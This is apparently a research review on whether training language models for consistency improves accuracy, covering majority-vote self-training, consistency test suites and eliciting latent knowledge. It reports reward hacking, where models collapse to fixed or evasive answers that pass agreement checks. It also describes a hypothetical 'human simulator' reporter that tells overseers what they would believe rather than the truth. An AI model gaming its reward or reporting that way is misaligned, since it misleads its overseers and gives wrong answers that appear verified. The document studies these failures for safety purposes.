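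They tested the model on new tasks and on eight other ways of biasing its answers. For most of these, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the table shows how often the model changed its answer. The control is the same model fine-tuned on its own answers to ordinary questions.

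| Source of bias | Before | Control | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares beside certain answers | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| A wrong answer already given by the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Misleading examples of past bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
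| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Learning to ignore a user's suggestion helped the model ignore several other things, though about a third of the average improvement also appeared in the control. It did not help the model ignore the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest this may be because that bias involves no piece of text that the model could learn to ignore.

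Training the model to ignore an added remark didn't make its answers more consistent across paraphrases either, though the two seem like the same skill. Chua and colleagues asked the model each of 600 questions in ten wordings and measured the spread of its answers in bits, where zero means the same answer every time. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after it, and the control also scored 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower figure was possible.

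Variety in the training data seems to affect how far consistency spreads. When Chua and colleagues worded the user's suggestion in dozens of ways, training reduced bias on the untrained types by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, found a larger effect in small language models that they trained from scratch on invented families. The models had to infer "B is the son of A" from "A is the father of B" for people who hadn't appeared in the training data. After training on 10,000 families, they got 13.5% right with one paragraph about each family and 95.0% with ten differently worded paragraphs about each.

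This may partly explain why Jiang and Zhai's reinforcement learning, with 19 word pairs, transferred better than their supervised training with six. They warn against concluding from this difference that one method is better, because the data, the objectives and the amount of computing all differed.

The clearest measurement of distance comes from an older paper, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), which used behavioural test suites. These are collections of small tests for particular abilities of a language system. Some tests have a known answer, and others are consistency checks. For example, changing a person's name shouldn't change the predicted sentiment of a sentence, and adding "very" shouldn't make the model less confident in its prediction. The suites group the tests into functions, such as handling a negated positive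 statement, and the functions into classes, such as negation.

Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each suite while leaving out one function, one whole class or one whole type of test at a time. The three types are tests with known answers, tests where the output should stay the same, and tests where it should move in a stated direction. The score combines the share of tests passed with performance on ordinary data. These figures are for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

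| Task | No training on tests | Same functions | New function | New class | New test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

The scores fall at every step away from the training data. By the last column, the gain has disappeared for sentiment and almost disappeared for duplicate questions, and the model scores worse on reading comprehension than if it had never trained on the tests. How quickly the gain disappears depends heavily on the task. With a new function, about four fifths of the gain remained in sentiment, but hardly any remained in reading comprehension.

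A closely related function can even be harder than a distant one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" is equivalent to "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" is not equivalent to "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model trained on one kind can learn to give the same verdict for every question pair of that shape, which is wrong for all pairs of the other kind. Models trained on neither kind did better.

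### When consistency improves and accuracy doesn't

Training only on the consistency checks led to the evasive solution. Luz de Araujo and Roth took a sentiment model that had already had ordinary training and fine-tuned it on the suite's consistency checks alone. The model then classified 95% of film-review sentences as negative, although only 47% were. It classified only 0.3% of the suite's own labelled sentences as negative, although 43% were. It almost always gave one answer for film reviews and the opposite answer for sentences that looked like the test suite. Giving a fixed answer within each group passes every check that requires the output to stay the same.

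Including tests with known answers did not always prevent this. One reading comprehension model trained on the whole suite passed roughly 90% of it, but the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of these models answered ordinary questions and the consistency checks with the first word, a full stop or nothing, while answering the suite's labelled questions almost perfectly. Mixing ordinary data back into the training kept the share of ordinary questions answered exactly right at 83.4%. This supports the advice of Pres and colleagues to keep the ordinary objective when adding a penalty for inconsistency.

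The trade-off is less drastic when a model checks its own answers. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) noticed that ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They had Alpaca-30B, an open model, answer questions and then judge its own answers. They fine-tuned it on the cases where answer and judgement agreed, then repeated the process. To keep the model from approving everything, they also asked it for deliberately wrong answers or shuffled the options.

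Training also improved consistency on new subject matter. Answers and judgements agreed in 86% of cases on a new set of factual questions, up from 71% before training, and in 87% of cases on writing styles left out of training, up from 66%. Both tests still used the same relation as the training, that a model should endorse its own answers.

Accuracy improved on average, but not steadily. The table shows two of the six tasks. The planning task is to change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that it comes to a given total.

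| Round | Arithmetic, consistency | Arithmetic, correct judgements | Planning, consistency | Planning, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 74.3% | 71.2% | 44.1% |
| 1 | 82.6% | 86.9% | 82.4% | 63.1% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 85.4% | 96.9% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 82.9% | 97.0% | 47.5% |

In the third round, the model was almost perfectly consistent on planning but had lost most of its gain in accuracy on that task. Li and colleagues say the later rounds kept performance at the same level, which is fair for the average over the six tasks but not for planning. Planning accuracy follows the pattern Karwowski and colleagues found in simulations, where the true reward first rises and then falls as the proxy improves.

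*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later measured the same relation more strictly, comparing a model's judgements with its probabilities for many candidate answers instead of only the answer it would give. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, an adapted version of Li and colleagues' method lowered the correlation between the two from 0.76 to 0.73 on a task about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, and from 0.58 to 0.55 on a task about synonyms. Training for agreement on selected cases did not make the model more consistent over the full range of answers.

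Rodriguez and colleagues propose RankAlign, which trains the model to rank its judgements in the same order as its answers. The correlation between the two rose to 0.94 on categories and 0.77 on synonyms. On synonyms, the judgements stayed about as accurate as before, but the model almost stopped producing correct answers, despite the higher correlation. The average reciprocal rank of the correct words, which is 1 when a correct word always comes first, fell from 0.179 to 0.0002, roughly equivalent to a drop from sixth place in the model's list to 5,000th.

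### What transferred at each distance

The experiments use different models and measures, so the table is better for comparing rows than individual numbers. None of them trained a forecaster on one of the ten probability relations and tested it on the other nine. The row for a new relation is the closest evidence on that question.

| Distance from training | What transferred | What did not |
|---|---|---|
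| New instances | Test-suite scores rose from 68–75 to 90–94 (Luz de Araujo and Roth) | Near-perfect ordering scores fell to 62–66% once the names were shuffled (Jiang and Zhai) |
| New wording or subject | Agreement rose from 60% to 84% with rewards for correct answers (Jiang and Zhai); from 66% to 87% on new writing styles (Li and colleagues); bias fell from 43 to 27 points (Chua and colleagues) | Agreement stayed at 57–58% after supervised training, with or without a consistency loss (Jiang and Zhai) |
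| New relation | One test-suite score of three rose slightly, from 74.7 to 75.3 (Luz de Araujo and Roth) | Consistency across paraphrases and across the order of options did not improve beyond the control (Chua and colleagues); the other two test-suite scores fell (Luz de Araujo and Roth) |
| Longer or compound cases | Changed answers on mixed rewrites fell from 31–37% to 14–17% with reinforcement learning, when the model also received a logic diagram (Liu and colleagues) | Agreement fell below chance on lines of 256 or more people (Jiang and Zhai) |

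## Training on agreement alone

Even when nobody knows the right answers, a developer can reward a model for giving matching answers when asked the same question several times. This is the simplest consistency check to train on. Most experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, but the researchers keep those answers out of training and use them only to measure its effect.

### The majority-vote reward

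Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the method as a loop:

1. The model answers each problem in a small batch many times, typically 32 times for each of 16 problems.
2. A program reads the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. That answer becomes the problem's label, as if it came from an answer key.
4. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
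5. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the loop starts again with the updated model.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gives 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. If the correct answer is 15, training on agreement alone rewards the five answers of 12 and not the two correct ones.

The method can still work because the most common answer is usually more accurate than a single response, so on many problems the model learns from answers slightly better than its own. Developers can also train the model this way on the same problems they want it to solve, which is called test-time reinforcement learning.

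### The most likely answer takes over

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the main objection as a proposition. As training on a problem continues, the probability of the model's initially most likely answer approaches 1. If that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

The reason is easiest to see with a slightly simpler reward that Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, also analyse. An answer's reward is the probability that another response agrees with it, so an answer with probability pᵢ earns pᵢ on average. Training raises answers that earn more than the average reward and lowers those that earn less. Under one standard form of the update, any two answers i and j then satisfy

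d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ − pⱼ.

The equation does not depend on which answer is correct. The leading answer extends its lead even if it is wrong, and does so faster as the lead grows. If three answers start at 40%, 35% and 25%, the first extends its lead over both of the others from the beginning.

A majority vote exaggerates the lead of the most common answer. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins about 87% of votes over 32 responses and becomes the label.

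The proposition describes the trend, but a finite group can put the second most likely answer ahead by luck, and a few such votes early in training can reverse the order for good. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how often this happens. Let g be the gap between the two leading answers in log odds, η the effective size of a training step, and σ the amount of noise that the votes contribute. If the gap is small and each answer's score can change independently, the runner-up wins with probability of about

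P(Y > g / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal random variable. A tie is a coin toss, and a lead of one unit of σ√η loses 16% of the time. Smaller steps favour the leader, because the noise of many votes averages out before the race is over.

In a real network the scores are not independent, since an update that lowers a third answer's score can also lower that of one of the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate each race. They trained three small models on multiple-choice questions with ten options, until one option had a probability of at least 95%. The simulations' predictions of whether the leading answer would win had Brier scores between 0.12 and 0.16. A statistical model that they fitted to the actual outcomes afterwards did worse, at 0.18 to 0.23.

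A model trained on agreement alone can settle on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one. Hwang and colleagues kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps. The models had settled on an answer to 1,792 of these questions, and none of those answers changed. For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions, so it could reach the right answer on those only through early luck or the influence of other questions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that developers could use predictions of which answers a model will settle on to decide where to spend a limited number of labels. Their models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the results may differ for longer answers.

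### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of their three training sets, the majority-vote reward roughly doubled its accuracy, about as much as training on the true answers did.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did when training on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at three quarters of what training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply, while training on true answers continued to bring slow gains. The majority-vote reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so anyone monitoring only the model's agreement with itself would have seen a sudden improvement. By the end, the model was writing what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem.

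A model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem. This is also easier to learn than mathematics, at least when the problems are hard.

In two examples from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a model reached the same solution, but training had damaged only its final answers and left its working intact. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with the majority-vote reward and looked at its responses at step 846. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The model derived the right formula, then again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the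 other responses to these problems also gave 0.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked agreement and accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the AIME 2024 competition. The share of responses that gave the majority answer rose much faster with the majority-vote reward than with a reward based on true answers. Accuracy stopped improving at around step 125, soon after agreement reached its limit. The table shows their results on three sets of problems. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the gain from majority voting as a share of the gain from true answers.

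| Problems | Before training | Majority vote | True answers | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 26% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 39% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 67% |

The comparison favours training on true answers over majority voting, because the models were tested on the same problems they trained on, and a model given the true answers can simply memorise them. Yang and colleagues treat the true-answer column as an upper limit. The trend down the table is more informative. Models that knew less at the start gained less from their own votes relative to an answer key. This suggests that the method works less well on the questions where a developer would most like to use it.

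### How wrong labels can still teach the right thing

Training with the majority-vote reward can correct some wrong majority answers by more than luck. Zhang and colleagues' proposition doesn't allow for this, because it treats each problem on its own. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with this reward and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Since the model never trained on these problems, the improvement must have come from training on others.

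Their explanation is that a training step adds up contributions from a whole batch of problems, all of which change the same parameters. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm to the model's answer on its own problem, and wrong labels matter mainly if their errors push the model in the same direction.

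A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of 256 problems would contribute a push of length 1 if its label were right. Wilson and colleagues found that such pushes are only slightly aligned, with an average cosine of about 0.022 on problems with a correct majority. The 256 pushes then add up to a length of

√(256 × (1 + 255 × 0.022)) ≈ 41.

If a quarter of the labels are wrong and each wrong label adds an error of length 1, the total error depends on the directions of the 64 errors. Errors in unrelated directions add up to only √64 = 8, which turns the update by about 11°, but errors in the same direction add up to 64 and outweigh the signal.

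Wilson and colleagues tested five models from two families and found that the errors from majority voting were no more aligned than those from a random reward. After they corrected for sampling noise, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. They then corrupted the true labels. Flipping 20% at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but flipping about 20% by a rule based on response length lowered the update's cosine with the correct direction to 0.29. Flipping 31% by such a rule lowered the cosine to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

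So a fairly high rate of error can be harmless, as long as the errors aren't shared. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worst where a misconception is widely held. Forecasts could easily have this problem, because a model that overestimates how quickly new technology spreads will make the same error on hundreds of questions, and its votes will confirm the error each time.

Even in their own runs, matching the direction of each step didn't produce as good a model as training on true answers. The most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of the MATH-500 problems before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on true answers. The errors in successive steps were also slightly aligned, so they built up faster than unrelated errors would.

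These runs lasted only 20 steps, whereas the collapses came after hundreds of steps, so the two sets of findings are compatible. The fixed answer 0 may be a shared error. Once 0 starts to win the vote on many problems, the wrong labels on those problems all push the model toward answering 0. This is a guess, as Wilson and colleagues did not study a collapse.

Hwang and colleagues' experiments support the idea that training on other questions affects which answer wins. When 64 questions shared the same parameters, the initially leading answer won on 68% of them, compared with a predicted 83% if each had trained alone. Influence from other questions can overturn a leading answer whether it is right or wrong.

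### What separates gain from collapse

The choice of starting model seems to matter most. Rahman and colleagues tried the majority-vote reward on several small models, and only one, which had been specialised in mathematics, improved steadily. A Llama model got worse at mathematics while its reward kept rising.

They trace the difference to how often a model's working supports its final answer, as judged by another language model. To test this, they prepared a small Llama model in several ways before the reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on problems with full written reasoning allowed it to benefit from majority voting, and extra training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the benefit larger. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help, even after the extra training. But they fine-tuned only on reasoning that had led to a correct answer, so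 this remedy depends on an answer key for some other set of problems.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse considerably by training on only the easiest third of DAPO, and the model did about as well as one trained on true answers to the full set. They could identify the easy problems without labels by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed most. This method assumes that agreement still indicates correctness, which a developer can't take for granted on questions beyond human ability.

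A third remedy is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to choose when to stop. Forecasts about 2040 can't be checked yet, so the developer would have to assume that their accuracy peaks at the same point as the accuracy of forecasts about next month.

The evidence on how many problems to use is mixed. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For almost every problem, the model settled on a single answer, after which all its responses earned the same reward and it had nothing more to learn. They suspect that a constant supply of new problems pushes a model to give the same answer to every problem. Wilson and colleagues recommend new and varied problems, because errors can accumulate when a model sees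 the same problems again. Both may be right. Repetition could reinforce wrong answers to individual problems, while training on new problems could keep rewarding agreement until the model gives the same answer to all of them. Neither group tested the two explanations against each other.

Developers can also take the labels from a source other than the current model. When Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers throughout, training was much more stable and about as effective. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly takes its supervision from a second view of the data, or from a source separate from the model being trained. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model gave much less of the correct update than labels from the current model, although they were nearly as accurate. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but reduce how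 much the model learns, and they stay wrong if the original majority was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CoVo, instead bases the reward on whether each step of the working makes the response's own final answer more likely than the answers that other responses reached. On MMLU, 82% of the steps in correct responses favoured the response's own answer, against 24% in incorrect ones. Such a reward would probably penalise a response that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0.

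However, the gain in accuracy was small. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% with CoVo, 67.8% with majority voting and 67.4% with one of the standard methods that use true answers. CoVo's main advantage was a reward that stayed accurate for longer during training. But CoVo also trains the link between working and answer, so by Goodhart's law the gap between 82% and 24% may shrink as the model learns to produce working that leads smoothly to whatever answer it is going to give.

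### Rewarding variety

If agreement makes a model commit too early, an obvious response is to add a reward for variety. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong such a reward has to be. In their simplest case there are n possible answers, and an extra term of strength c pulls the model towards giving all of them equally often. Three things can happen:

- If c is below 1/n, the model almost always commits to the answer that was most likely at the start.
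- If c is above n / (4(n − 1)), it ends up giving every answer equally often.
- In between, the outcome depends on how far ahead the leading answer was at the start.

For ten answers, the two thresholds are 0.10 and about 0.28. At c = 0.09, the leading answer still ends up with 91% of the probability. Above 0.28, training erases everything the model had learned about the question.

When the majority answer is wrong, no value of c corrects it, because a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order. Such a term can keep the correct answer among the responses but can't move it to the top. In this analysis, raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, does even less, because it changes only how fast the model collapses, not whether it does.

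Hwang and Hwang found the same limit in practice. On MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 responses was correct, but it made a single response less likely to be correct. The bonus is useful to a developer who has another way to pick out the correct response. Yang and colleagues gave less weight to problems where the answers were too uniform and also improved the voting. They gained about two percentage points on average over plain majority voting.

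### Fixed answers and hedged answers

The evasive answers in these experiments were fixed, such as 0, rather than vague. This is because a program sets the reward by comparing the final answers, usually numbers or formulas, so a vague answer earns no more reward than a definite one that every response repeats.

Other kinds of question could encourage more hedging. If a developer rewarded a forecaster for giving the same probability each time, the forecaster could earn the full reward by answering 50% to everything, or 3% to everything. It would be more likely to settle on 50% if the developer also penalised it when its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't add up to 100%.

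Written answers raise a similar problem. If another language model judges whether two responses agree, training could favour saying less. Two detailed answers to a policy question will probably differ somewhere, while two responses that say "it depends on the circumstances" match perfectly. This is a prediction based on how the reward is defined, and none of the experiments here tested it.

### Searching for coherent labels

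A developer can search for a whole set of labels that are consistent with each other, instead of rewarding one response at a time. An early example is contrast-consistent search, in which Burns and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of opposite statements. Farquhar and colleagues proved that its loss doesn't distinguish the true labelling from any other consistent one, so something else is needed to identify the true labelling.

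Internal coherence maximisation, which Wen and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), adds a stronger condition. It searches for labels that score highly on

α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The second is a consistency check, which counts pairs of labels that can't both be right. Both parts are necessary, because giving every example the same label would make the labels very easy to predict.

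Most of the information comes from the first part. Labels that follow a concept the model already understands are easier to predict than arbitrary labels, so this method rules out most of the labellings that contrast-consistent search allows. Wen and colleagues found that training on these labels could match training on true labels for several tasks.

One of their tasks was to guess an author's gender from a piece of writing. Human labels were perfectly consistent but only about 60% accurate, where random guessing would be about 50% accurate. Training on the model's own labels worked better. A developer who judged the human labels by their consistency would have trusted them completely.

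However, the concept that makes labels easiest to predict need not be truth. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a concept that isn't already salient, or prominent, in the model. Canavan and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which some other feature was more salient than truth, and none of the label-free methods they tried worked reliably on them. Errors in labels that follow such a feature are systematic, like those Wilson and colleagues introduced by flipping labels according to response length, so adding more examples would not cancel them out.

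## What a pass on a held-out relation says about correctness

Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on negation and paraphrase, keeps conditional out of training, and finds that the forecaster passes conditional anyway. The developer would like to conclude that the forecasts are accurate, which takes three premises:

1. The held-out relation did not affect training, even indirectly.
2. A model that had only patched the trained relations would fail the held-out one.
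3. A model that is coherent beyond its training is probably right.

If the first two premises hold, a pass is good evidence that the model's coherence extends beyond the trained relations. Concluding that the model is accurate requires the third premise, for which the test provides no evidence.

### Relations that training covers indirectly

Some relations follow from others. Double conditional, for example, is conditional applied twice. Conditional requires

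F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B)

and, with "A and B" treated as a single event,

F(A and B) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C).

Substituting the first line into the second gives the double conditional relation. A developer who trains a model on the conditional relation and holds out the double conditional relation is therefore mostly testing new instances of a relation the model was trained on.

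The link between the trained relations and the held-out one can be harder to spot. "But" requires F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A). If the model gives equivalent events the same probability, applying "but" to the events "A and B" and B also requires F(B) = F(A and B) + F(B but not A). Subtracting one equation from the other gives "and-or". So a model that has fully learned "but" and paraphrase will pass "and-or" without training on it, and a pass shows little more than that the training worked. A model that has learned them only roughly may still fail, because the errors add up.

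A held-out relation can also influence a model through its training data. Paleka and colleagues published their code and questions, so a later model may have trained on them. A developer who compares several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best held-out score has also used the relation to shape the model, even if the relation was never part of the training objective.

### How far a pass shifts the odds

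Whether a patched model would fail the held-out check depends on which relations the developer trained on and which one they held out. A forecaster that learned to satisfy negation and paraphrase by always answering 50% will also pass expected evidence, so the developer would need to hold out a relation such as "but" to expose it. In the ArbitrageForecaster experiment, the forecaster failed the "and" check far more often after negation was repaired, which was a clear warning.

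As with a trained relation, the value of a pass depends on how often right and wrong models pass. Suppose half of all models are right, and right models pass 90% of the time. If wrong models pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a model is right from 50% to 82%. If training on other relations carries over to the held-out one, so that wrong models pass 80% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 53%.

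The next table shows one way to get these numbers. It splits the 800 wrong models into those that only patched the trained relations, which pass 10% of the time, and those whose answers describe a coherent but false world, which pass 90% of the time, the same rate as right models.

| | Little carries over | Much carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Right models | 800 | 800 |
| Coherent but wrong models | 100 | 700 |
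| Patched models | 700 | 100 |
| Right models that pass | 720 | 720 |
| Coherent but wrong models that pass | 90 | 630 |
| Patched models that pass | 70 | 10 |
| Chance that a passing model is coherent | 92% | 99% |
| Chance that a passing model is right | 82% | 53% |

The test removes most of the patched models but doesn't change the ratio of right models to coherent but wrong ones, which is 8 to 1 in the first column and 8 to 7 in the second. Testing more held-out relations would remove the remaining patched models. The share of passing models that are right would then be 89% in the first column and 53% in the second, and further tests wouldn't raise it.

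The better coherence generalises to held-out relations, the weaker a pass on one is as evidence that the model is correct. The training may still be worthwhile if it also makes wrong models correct, but the held-out test can't show whether it has.

### What a failure still proves

A failure proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, whatever the model was trained on. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues mainly used relations that always hold. They accepted that they might find fewer errors so that they could be sure each violation was a real error. A failure on a held-out relation also proves that the model is not globally coherent.

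A failure on a held-out relation doesn't prove that the model is wrong in general, since a model can be accurate enough for its purpose and still contradict itself occasionally. In the first column of the table, 80 right models and 640 wrong ones fail, so a failing model has an 11% chance of being right. In the second column, 80 right models and 160 wrong ones fail, so the chance is 33%. When coherence carries over well, both a pass and a failure become less informative about the model as a whole.

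### Why consistency on many relations might indicate truth

The best general argument for the third premise is the variety argument. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model without a consistent world model will have difficulty passing many different checks. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth.

Like a witness under cross-examination, a model that makes up answers has to keep each new one consistent with all the others. This is hard because even ten events form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and a model that receives each question in a separate session can't see its earlier answers. A model with a single picture of the world avoids the problem by basing every answer on it. If the model acquired that picture by predicting real text and real events, the picture should also be fairly accurate, because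 an inaccurate one would have led to bad predictions.

This argument is reasonable where the training data would have exposed an error, but weaker where the data contain the same error. Paleka and colleagues mention a study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat human falsehoods. A model that has picked up a popular misconception can repeat it however the question is worded. Paraphrase is only one relation, and wrong answers can easily satisfy it, so this result doesn't refute the variety argument. But the implications of a misconception can also be consistent with each other.

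### The human simulator

A model can also have an accurate picture of the world and report a different one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened from the video.

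Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the relevant fact in the predictor's state and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. Their answers differ only when people would be fooled. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video looks normal, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training may favour the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces any mistakes in the human labels and the direct translator does not.

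A forecaster could similarly report what well-informed analysts would expect. If it copied their answers one by one, it would also copy their contradictions, which a consistency check could catch. But the human simulator does its own inference from people's model of the world. If it does this exactly, its answers about any one situation all come from a single probability distribution, so it passes all ten relations even though it is wrong wherever the people's model is wrong.

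A model can pass a consistency check every time and still give wrong answers. This would happen if it reproduced the human guesses about authors' gender in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which were perfectly consistent but often wrong.

Checks across different situations are harder for a human simulator to pass. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which some harmless-looking action leads to camera tampering 49% of the time and the vault protects the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond appears safe in about half of cases. People don't know about the link and think tampering and protection each have a 1% chance. The human simulator therefore assigns the two explanations equal probability whenever the diamond appears safe. Over many cases, it reports tampering 25% of the time and protection 25% of the time, but almost never both, although independent events with those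 rates would coincide about 6% of the time. A person who noticed this pattern might suspect that the answers and the predictions came from different models of the world.

But if the developer penalises such patterns in training, a bad reporter can learn to avoid them. It could start from the human simulator's answers, look for suspicious correlations, and adjust the answers to cancel them while still matching the video. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They are less sure it would be easy to carry out. If the developer picks the situations at random, staying consistent across all of them might take more computation than answering honestly, though they describe their argument as far from conclusive.

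A follow-up contest for solutions revealed another way a reporter's answers can be consistent but wrong. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could satisfy this by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the video, then answering every question about that world. The video doesn't show whether someone tampered with the camera, so the reporter could get this most important question wrong without contradicting anything people can see.

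These are worst-case examples, and they don't show how often training produces such a model. The closest thing to a real case is Farquhar and colleagues' finding that some probes learned a named person's opinion of a film instead of the film review's sentiment. But the human simulator is a bigger problem for the third premise than an arbitrary false world, because ordinary training on human answers could plausibly favour the simulator.

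### When agreement supports truth

Philosophers have asked more generally when the coherence of a set of reports is a reason to believe them. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, even if each of them is fairly unreliable (described in Olsson 2025, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). There are many false stories, so independent false witnesses would be unlikely to pick the same one. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement could have this effect even if no single report had any credibility on its own.

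On the usual definition of independence, Lewis was right. Each report multiplies the odds of a claim by

P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false),

and the ratios of independent reports multiply together. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and each witness is twice as likely to report it if it is true. One report raises the chance to 18%, two to 31% and three to 47%. If the witnesses are equally likely to report the claim either way, each ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, however many of them agree.

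Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, extend this to reports that fit together without being identical. Let aᵢ be the initial probability that exactly i of n reported statements are false, and let x be the chance that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the chance that it does so if it is true. After all n reports, the probability that every statement is true is

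a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

Suppose three statements have a 10% chance of all being true, and x is 0.5. If the statements fit together so tightly that they are either all true or all false, then a₃ is 0.9 and the reports raise that chance to 47%. If instead exactly one statement is false whenever they aren't all true, then a₁ is 0.9 and the reports raise it only to 18%. Coherence makes a large difference here, but it makes none if the sources answer at random (x = 1), which leaves the chance at 10%, or never report anything false (x = 0), which raises it to 100%.

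The formula also assumes that the sources are independent, and Bovens and Hartmann use a murder case to show two ways this can fail. Three witnesses report that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but this means little if the witnesses agreed on it beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

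Consistency training can leave a model's accuracy unchanged but make a consistency check useless for picking out its better answers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and its errors on a question and on its negation are independent. The two answers are consistent 58% of the time, and when they are, both are right in 84% of cases. Training then teaches the model to derive the second answer from the first. The answers are now always consistent, and both are right 70% of the time.

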